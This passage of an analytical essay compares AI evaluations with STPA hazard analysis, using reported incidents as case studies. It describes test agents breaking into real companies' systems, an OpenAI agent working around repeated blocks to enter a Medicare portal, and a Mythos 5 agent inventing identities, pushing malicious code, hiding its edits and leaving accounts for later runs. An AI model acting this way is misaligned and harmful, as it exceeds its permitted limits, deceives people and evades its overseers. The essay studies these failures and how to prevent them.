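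Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that OpenAI's model had also attacked a website with the same name as its fictional target. Irregular may have reused one exercise for several clients. If so, their tests would all have had the same target name and the same open connection.

Irregular told Martin on 7 August that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether other clients were affected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that Google's case was part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. If that is right, Irregular already knew about Google when it declined to answer. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, which conflicts with Anthropic's account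 of a breach in April.

### What a shared contractor changes

Constantin argues that four developers independently losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, but that one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. The shared contractor does weaken the four cases as evidence of a general problem, because they all resulted from one configuration error.

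The contractor also changes how risk is distributed. Suppose, using an invented figure, that any contractor has a 5% chance of leaving its tests open in a given year.

| | Four developers, each with its own contractor | Four developers with one contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer is affected | 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000 | 5% |

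On average, the same number of developers are affected whether or not they share a contractor. With a shared contractor, errors are rarer, but each one affects every client. One repair also protects every client, as long as the contractor tells them what went wrong.

News of the error eventually spread between the companies, but indirectly. OpenAI disclosed its Hugging Face incident, which prompted Anthropic to review its transcripts. Anthropic then told Irregular, which told other developers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned of its own breach this way. A diagram of the control structure would show an arrow from each developer to Irregular, but nobody above all five companies with the authority to stop the tests or demand a report.

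OpenAI's public announcement about a different kind of incident had prompted another developer to check its own tests. This counts against Google's reason for not disclosing its breaches publicly, which was that they had caused the companies no harm. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but confirmed the breaches publicly only after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Telling the companies let them secure their systems, but it could not prompt other developers to check their tests.

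A developer also remains partly responsible for a test when it hires a contractor to run it. In August, a letter on the website of the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and its rules for approving tests with weaker safeguards. A developer can improve all three even when another company runs the machines. Anthropic likewise concluded that contractors' test systems need the same monitoring and protection as its own.

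Commercial pressure seems unlikely to enforce better controls. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Irregular's technology chief, Omer Nevo, says that the company lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them grew stronger. Staying with Irregular may be reasonable, since a contractor that has just repaired a fault is not obviously riskier than a new one, but it means developers have to obtain better controls through their contracts and inspections.

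### Eighty-four days to an email

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, which involved looking things up online. No contractor had left a connection open by mistake. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November to reconstruct what followed.

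After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Services Australia, which runs the portal, described the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia.

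| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not know of the break-in | 18 June to 12 August | At most 55 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email waits in the agency's inbox | 10 to 11 September | About 1½ days |
| The agency checks the report, then takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office still does not know | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

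The delays in the first two rows had different causes and add up to the 84 days that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised. For the first 55 days, OpenAI lacked feedback about what its agent had done, until it found the break-in during a review of old test and training runs. It then had the information for 29 days before passing it on.

OpenAI said that it had spent this time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to give the agencies a complete account, but later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Checking first has some value, because a vague or mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but the weakness that the agent had used stayed open while OpenAI investigated.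 Anyone else who found it could have used it during the 34 days from 12 August, when OpenAI already knew about it, until the agency took the portal offline.

The email then arrived in a mailbox for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it also attracted hoaxes. This is an interface hazard, because a short message about a break-in by an AI agent reached the right agency through a channel that gave staff little reason to treat it as urgent. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence service responsible for cybersecurity, five days after the email arrived. The country's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in after nine days.

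The agency had its own reasons for keeping the matter quiet. On 18 September, its head of information security wrote in a text message that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese announced the break-in the following week. So although OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay in telling the government, it was not necessarily responsible for all of the delay in telling the public.

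### Remedies since July

Irregular says it fixed the open connection within a day. It also promised a white paper on running such tests safely. Bloomberg noted in November that Lahav had disclosed few technical details about the error, which makes it hard for other testing companies to check whether they have the same one.

Anthropic announced continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on its contractors. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training and made organisational changes. Google worked with Irregular to change its testing process.

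On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incident reports. Cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to issue an initial notice as soon as possible. The Australian case was not among the six, even though OpenAI had known about it for five weeks. Delaying a public announcement makes sense because it gives the victim time to repair a weakness before attackers hear of it, but that would not justify a delay in warning the victim.

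Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI, while a separate investigation examines the break-in. The government is also seeking advice on whether anyone committed an offence, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The minister responsible for Services Australia acknowledged that the agency could manage the mailbox better. Direct contact between AI developers and the signals directorate could have removed most of the five days the warning took to reach the directorate, but would not have shortened the 84 days before the warning.

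### Whether the models should have stopped anyway

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and set-up around the model in a test. According to its prompt, the model had to capture the flag and had no internet access, so Anthropic thinks it had some reason to treat everything it encountered as part of the exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour.

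But the same open connection led to different behaviour once a model had signs that its target was real.

| Model | Runs with a breach | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the target was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was not |
| Anthropic's internal research model | 1 | Recognised that the target was real and stopped |
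| Google's Gemini | 3 | Recognised that the targets were real and stopped |

Under Thomas's procedure for loss scenarios, Opus 4.7 made a wrong decision even though it had correct information by then. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Better isolation would have prevented the attack but not corrected that decision.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. The prompt contained false information, but early in the run the model reasoned correctly that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because the machines' calendar showed the year 2026. It also went to great lengths to get an account for publishing the package. Anthropic concedes that this fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

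We can't determine from the table how much safer newer models are. The four Opus runs all used the same scenario, and the account of Gemini comes from Google itself. Anthropic says its three cases were not a controlled comparison. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that Anthropic's later assessment found that biased reasoning had decreased in newer production models and that further training can reduce it, but that Anthropic still did not know exactly what causes it. Anthropic arranged for METR to review the incidents with access to staff and further transcripts.

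A developer could test for this behaviour directly by placing a model in a closed environment, giving it increasingly clear signs that a target is real, and recording when the model stops. The number of flags captured would not reveal this behaviour, and a model that stopped out of caution might score lower than one that carried on.

Misconfiguration is a less convincing explanation when testers intend the model to be online. Martin describes an evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model used deception and malicious code against real software developers. Lahav and the institute both argue that controlled internet access may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. If testers follow that advice, they can no longer protect outsiders by keeping the model offline. The Medicare agent was also meant to be online, and it worked around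 repeated blocks even though its task was only to find statistics.

In the Irregular tests, closing the connection would have been the more effective control. Even the models that stopped had already broken into someone's system, so a model that reliably stopped would only have limited the damage. The Medicare agent could not do its task without the internet, so OpenAI needed either a model that would accept a refusal or a rule outside the model that limited what the agent could send to a website.

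## How far these findings can be trusted

A hazard analyst might well have suggested checking whether Irregular's test machines could reach the internet, but this is a judgment made in hindsight, since nobody seems to have published a hazard analysis of those tests beforehand. Much of the evidence for system-level analysis has a similar weakness. Analysts have either explained a loss after it happened or listed hazards in a system that nobody then evaluated or monitored in use.

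### What would count as a miss

To show that an evaluation misses hazards that a hazard analysis finds, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same system before its release. Independent judges would then count the findings without knowing which method produced each. After the system had run for a year or so, the judges would compare both lists with the actual losses and near misses.

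Suppose that 20 hazards had led to a loss or a near miss by then. The numbers are invented.

| | Evaluators had found it | Evaluators had not found it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts had listed it | 4 | 8 |
| Analysts had not listed it | 5 | 3 |

The evaluators found 9 of the 20 hazards (45%) and the analysts 12 (60%). The 8 hazards that only the analysts listed support the case for hazard analysis, and the 5 that only the evaluators found are a reason to keep evaluating. The length of each list also matters. If the analysts had listed 400 hazards and the evaluators 30, only 3% of the analysts' hazards would have occurred, compared with 30% of the evaluators'.

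In such a trial, if the company fixes a hazard on the list, the loss never happens and a useful warning looks like a false alarm. A cheaper design that avoids this problem would be to give analysts the design documents of an older product, whose faults are known but not to them, and count how many they find. This would work less well with a language model as the analyst, because its training data may describe the faults.

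No published study seems to have made either comparison for an AI system. Schulker compared his unsafe control actions with available metrics, not with test results, and no evaluation accompanied the 21 attacks proposed on the drone swarm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* finds that an STPA of an agent deployed inside an AI company identified causes that unstructured hazard analysis may miss, but it does not compare the STPA with model evaluations. OpenAI evaluated the GPT-4o update, released it and then had to withdraw it, but there is no earlier hazard analysis to compare with the evaluations.

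### Google's claim about four incidents

The best evidence that STPA finds hazards in time comes from ordinary software. Google first used the method in 2020. In a pilot study of service reliability, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", according to *STPA at Google*, a 2021 report by Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, who helped to develop STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* quotes this passage, but the report itself is not on Google's public list of its material on the method and may not be public at all, so it is hard for outsiders to check which incidents Falzone and Thomas counted.

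The claim was made after the incidents had happened, and it is much easier to recognise a known cause in a long list than to pick it out beforehand. The claim also holds only if engineers would have fixed the defects had they known about them. The quotation doesn't give the total number of major incidents, and preventing four out of five would be much more remarkable than preventing four out of fifty.

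Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* questions this way of counting in general. Managers ask how many past incidents a technique would have prevented, then assume it will prevent the same share of future ones. The post suggests thinking of reliability work as improving the odds instead. Even an amateur can produce a retrospective success. The self-described amateur who writes the blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to an outage at Amazon's cloud service, using limited public information, and concluded that the method would have uncovered the problems in advance. That may be true, but the blogger already knew which part of the system to examine.

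In USENIX's *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and his colleague Ben Treynor Sloss describe one incident in detail. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, the program received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage, so it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

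Two pieces of feedback, the usage figure and the notice of the pending cut, were wrong or missing. Testing the program's calculation would have revealed neither problem, because the program calculated a suitable quota for the figure it had received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers had paid close attention to the calculation but understood the feedback less well, a pattern the two have since seen in other systems. They report that their analyses found hundreds of scenarios and took a few engineer-weeks each, but not how many of those scenarios would have led to an outage or how many an ordinary design review would have caught.

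A second Google case is stronger because the analysis came before the loss. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a program that keeps road closures on Google Maps up to date. An outside supplier sends full lists of closed roads, and the program compares each list with the one before and sends Maps only the differences.

Suppose 25th Street first appears in the second snapshot. The program sends Maps an instruction to close the street, but it has no effect. The third snapshot also lists the street, so the program finds no difference and never resends the instruction. Drivers see an open road for as long as the closure lasts. The program is designed as if Maps always matches the previous snapshot, and it gets no feedback when that is wrong. In the revised design, it also receives the closures that Maps shows.

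Klein and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they stress that no component failed, because one instruction had to go astray before the design turned that momentary error into a lasting one. They say the analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and that the flaw would have meant months of work if it had been found later.

They also say that the incident "never happened" because of STPA, but nobody can confirm this. The instruction might never have been lost, or a tester might have dropped one on purpose and noticed that the next update did not repair the damage. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, asserts that STPA caught critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed, but he leads the work he describes. Google's continued use of STPA is some evidence in its favor, because the company has no obvious reason to promote the method to outsiders. One of its engineers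 has applied STPA and CAST to dozens of critical internal systems. None of these accounts compares STPA with an evaluation of a language model, so they support the method's use on AI products only by analogy.

### Possibilities without rates

STPA gives no rates, whereas an evaluator can at least report that an agent leaked data in 3 of 1,000 runs. A company with hundreds of loss scenarios and a dozen engineers can therefore fairly complain that STPA's list does not help it decide where to start. To address this, Google's engineers chart each possible fix by effort and impact after the analysis and look for those that combine low effort with high impact, although they also rely on judgement to place the fixes on the chart.

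Defenders of STPA can answer that some losses are unacceptable however rarely they happen. Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that Google has long given its services "error budgets", which are agreed amounts of failure that it tolerates. This works for slow web pages, but the budget for privacy breaches and lost data is zero. The argument is sound, but it does not help a company with 300 scenarios for such losses decide which 40 to fix this year.

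A better answer is that people can measure how often a hazard occurs without waiting for a loss. A system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before anything bad happens, as Google's infrastructure did for weeks while the mistaken quota cut was pending. A company that counts such states can estimate its losses:

expected losses per year = hazards per year × chance that a hazard leads to a loss

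If the quota program schedules 12 mistaken cuts a year and one in twenty causes an outage (both figures are invented), Google should expect 0.6 outages a year, or three every five years. The shop with the refund assistant could likewise count the hours in which its document index holds an outdated rule. The analysis identifies what to count, and the company can then measure it in the running system. The chance that a hazard leads to a loss is harder to estimate when the loss is rare and severe, because the company may never have seen one.

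An evaluator's rate is not a full answer either, because it holds only for the users, data and tools in the test.

### The same method in different hands

Two teams that analyse the same system with STPA may draw different diagrams and list different hazards, and there is no simple way to tell which team did better. By contrast, a model's score on a benchmark should be similar whoever runs it, as long as the settings are the same.

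*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a multi-year, government-funded project to apply STPA to an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The engineers were experienced and talented, but the results disappointed the sponsor, who needed to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors interviewed the people involved and checked the work against SAE J3307, a March 2025 industry standard that defines what a team must do before it can claim to have carried out an STPA.

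| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| Not applicable | | 2 |

The project earned 12 of 204 possible points, or about 6%. The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its required activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality control, and they recommend providing all three.

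A published STPA of an AI product can contain losses, hazards and unsafe control actions without being a sound analysis. Schulker's list of 17 unsafe control actions, for example, followed the handbook only loosely. The low score is partly unfair because, as the auditors acknowledge, the standard did not exist when much of the work was done.

Thomas and Young also have a stake in the diagnosis, because Thomas helped to develop STPA and Young created STPA-Sec, and blaming the engineers' training protects the method. If every disappointing STPA is blamed on poor execution, no result could count against the method. One poorly executed project also cannot show that a well-executed one would have succeeded. As evidence that it would, Thomas and Young cite a US Air Force team that followed their recommended steps in one to two weeks before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI. A fair test would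 score many projects against the standard and have someone else judge how useful each one was.

Early trials of language models as analysts were discouraging. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. Its first answer listed component faults, such as a malfunctioning thermal control system, instead of states of the whole satellite, such as an unstable orbit. When he corrected it, the new answer changed a few words and included a statement that it had followed the handbook. After 22 rounds of expert review and about two hours, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards. Thomas estimates that, after half an hour of learning, a person new to STPA would need 10 to 20 minutes and one to three rounds of review for the same task.

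The human figures come from his teaching experience rather than a parallel trial. He used simple prompts on a model that is now more than two years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. However, Kaya and colleagues found in 2025 that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini, working alone, used systems thinking or built properly on its earlier answers. By July 2026, a newer model could fill every slot in the tool from *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, but the tool's designers still leave the judgement to the engineer.

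With these tools, the results still depend on the analyst. In that tool, one model produced about five times as many unsafe control actions as another from the same description, a wider gap than one would hope to see between two trained teams. Thomas's other worry also still applies to later models than the one he tested. Most of ChatGPT's wrong answers would have looked reasonable to someone without training in STPA. A reviewer who receives a large number of results may check only for the mistakes that people usually make, and a language model can make different ones.

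### Whether a list can be complete

Klein and colleagues describe the output of STPA as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), however, describes its own analysis as accurate but "not exhaustive". That analysis covered a programme that selects training material about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 working hours in all.

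The stronger claim has some basis. An analyst who goes through the four kinds of unsafe control action will not forget to ask about timing. The causes can also be divided into types. In the workshop by Klein and colleagues, an engineer fails to restore the earlier version of a faulty service. Either the engineer saw the errors and decided wrongly, the errors never reached the engineer, the order to restore the earlier version was lost, or the order arrived but the service did not change.

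Those four cases cover every possibility for the controllers in the diagram, but analysts still have to work out how each case could come about, and they may not find every cause. In one of the workshop's scenarios, two teams share responsibility for alerts and each expects the other to respond. An analyst would learn this only from somebody who knows how the teams work. Analysts can also overlook something basic, as the blue team in the drone exercise did with the uncontrollable drone.

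Although nobody can prove that a list is complete, two teams can estimate how much they have missed. Biologists use the same technique to count fish: they mark a first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. If one team finds *a* hazards, another finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a × b / c

Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 20 of them are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are probably about half of all the hazards, which makes the total about 60. Together the teams have listed 50, so about 10 are still missing.

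The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Real teams tend to find the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, so the estimate is usually too low. Two STPA teams are particularly likely to miss the same hazards because they use the same method. An STPA team and a team of evaluators would make a better pair, but they would find different kinds of hazard, which could make the estimate too high.

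Neither model evaluations nor system-level analyses can be shown to have found every hazard. A benchmark covers only the questions somebody thought of, and a good score gives no information about the others. A control structure makes some omissions visible, because a reviewer can notice that the diagram leaves out, for example, the people who load documents into the store.

### Evaluators who connect agents to the internet

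The comparisons so far may underrate evaluations, because evaluators increasingly test agents with tools in realistic surroundings. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It tested seven models in 122 runs, deliberately gave the agents access to the live internet, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, though no agent broke out of its test environment.

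| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also sent people files and messages to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

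Evaluators exposed this hazard, which involves strangers, a public website and several agents, without using hazard analysis. A test consisting only of questions to the model could not have produced this behaviour. This is good evidence that evaluations can go beyond prompts and answers.

The AISI incident is weaker evidence that the evaluators were looking for the hazard. The agents' task was to solve a security challenge, and a record of which agents solved it would not have shown whom they had tried to deceive. The evaluation had no dedicated monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began, because general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour.

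The test setup also had hazards of the kind that system-level analysts look for. Misconfigured prompts led some agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended limits, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough. One agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, which agents in later runs found and used.

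Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, but this rate is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent if one agent could pass its methods to the next. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. It says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives the same figures but takes them from AISI's report, so it is not independent confirmation. AISI planned a review by METR.

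AISI removed the filters to measure the most the models could do, but the public versions keep them. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a product's filters, permissions and staff would have stopped the agent. Finding out would require testing all three together.

AISI now intends to justify internet access for each test, monitor agents as they work, and assume from the start that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. If it publishes how many cases it finds, outsiders will have a first indication of how often evaluators miss hazards that their own tests expose.
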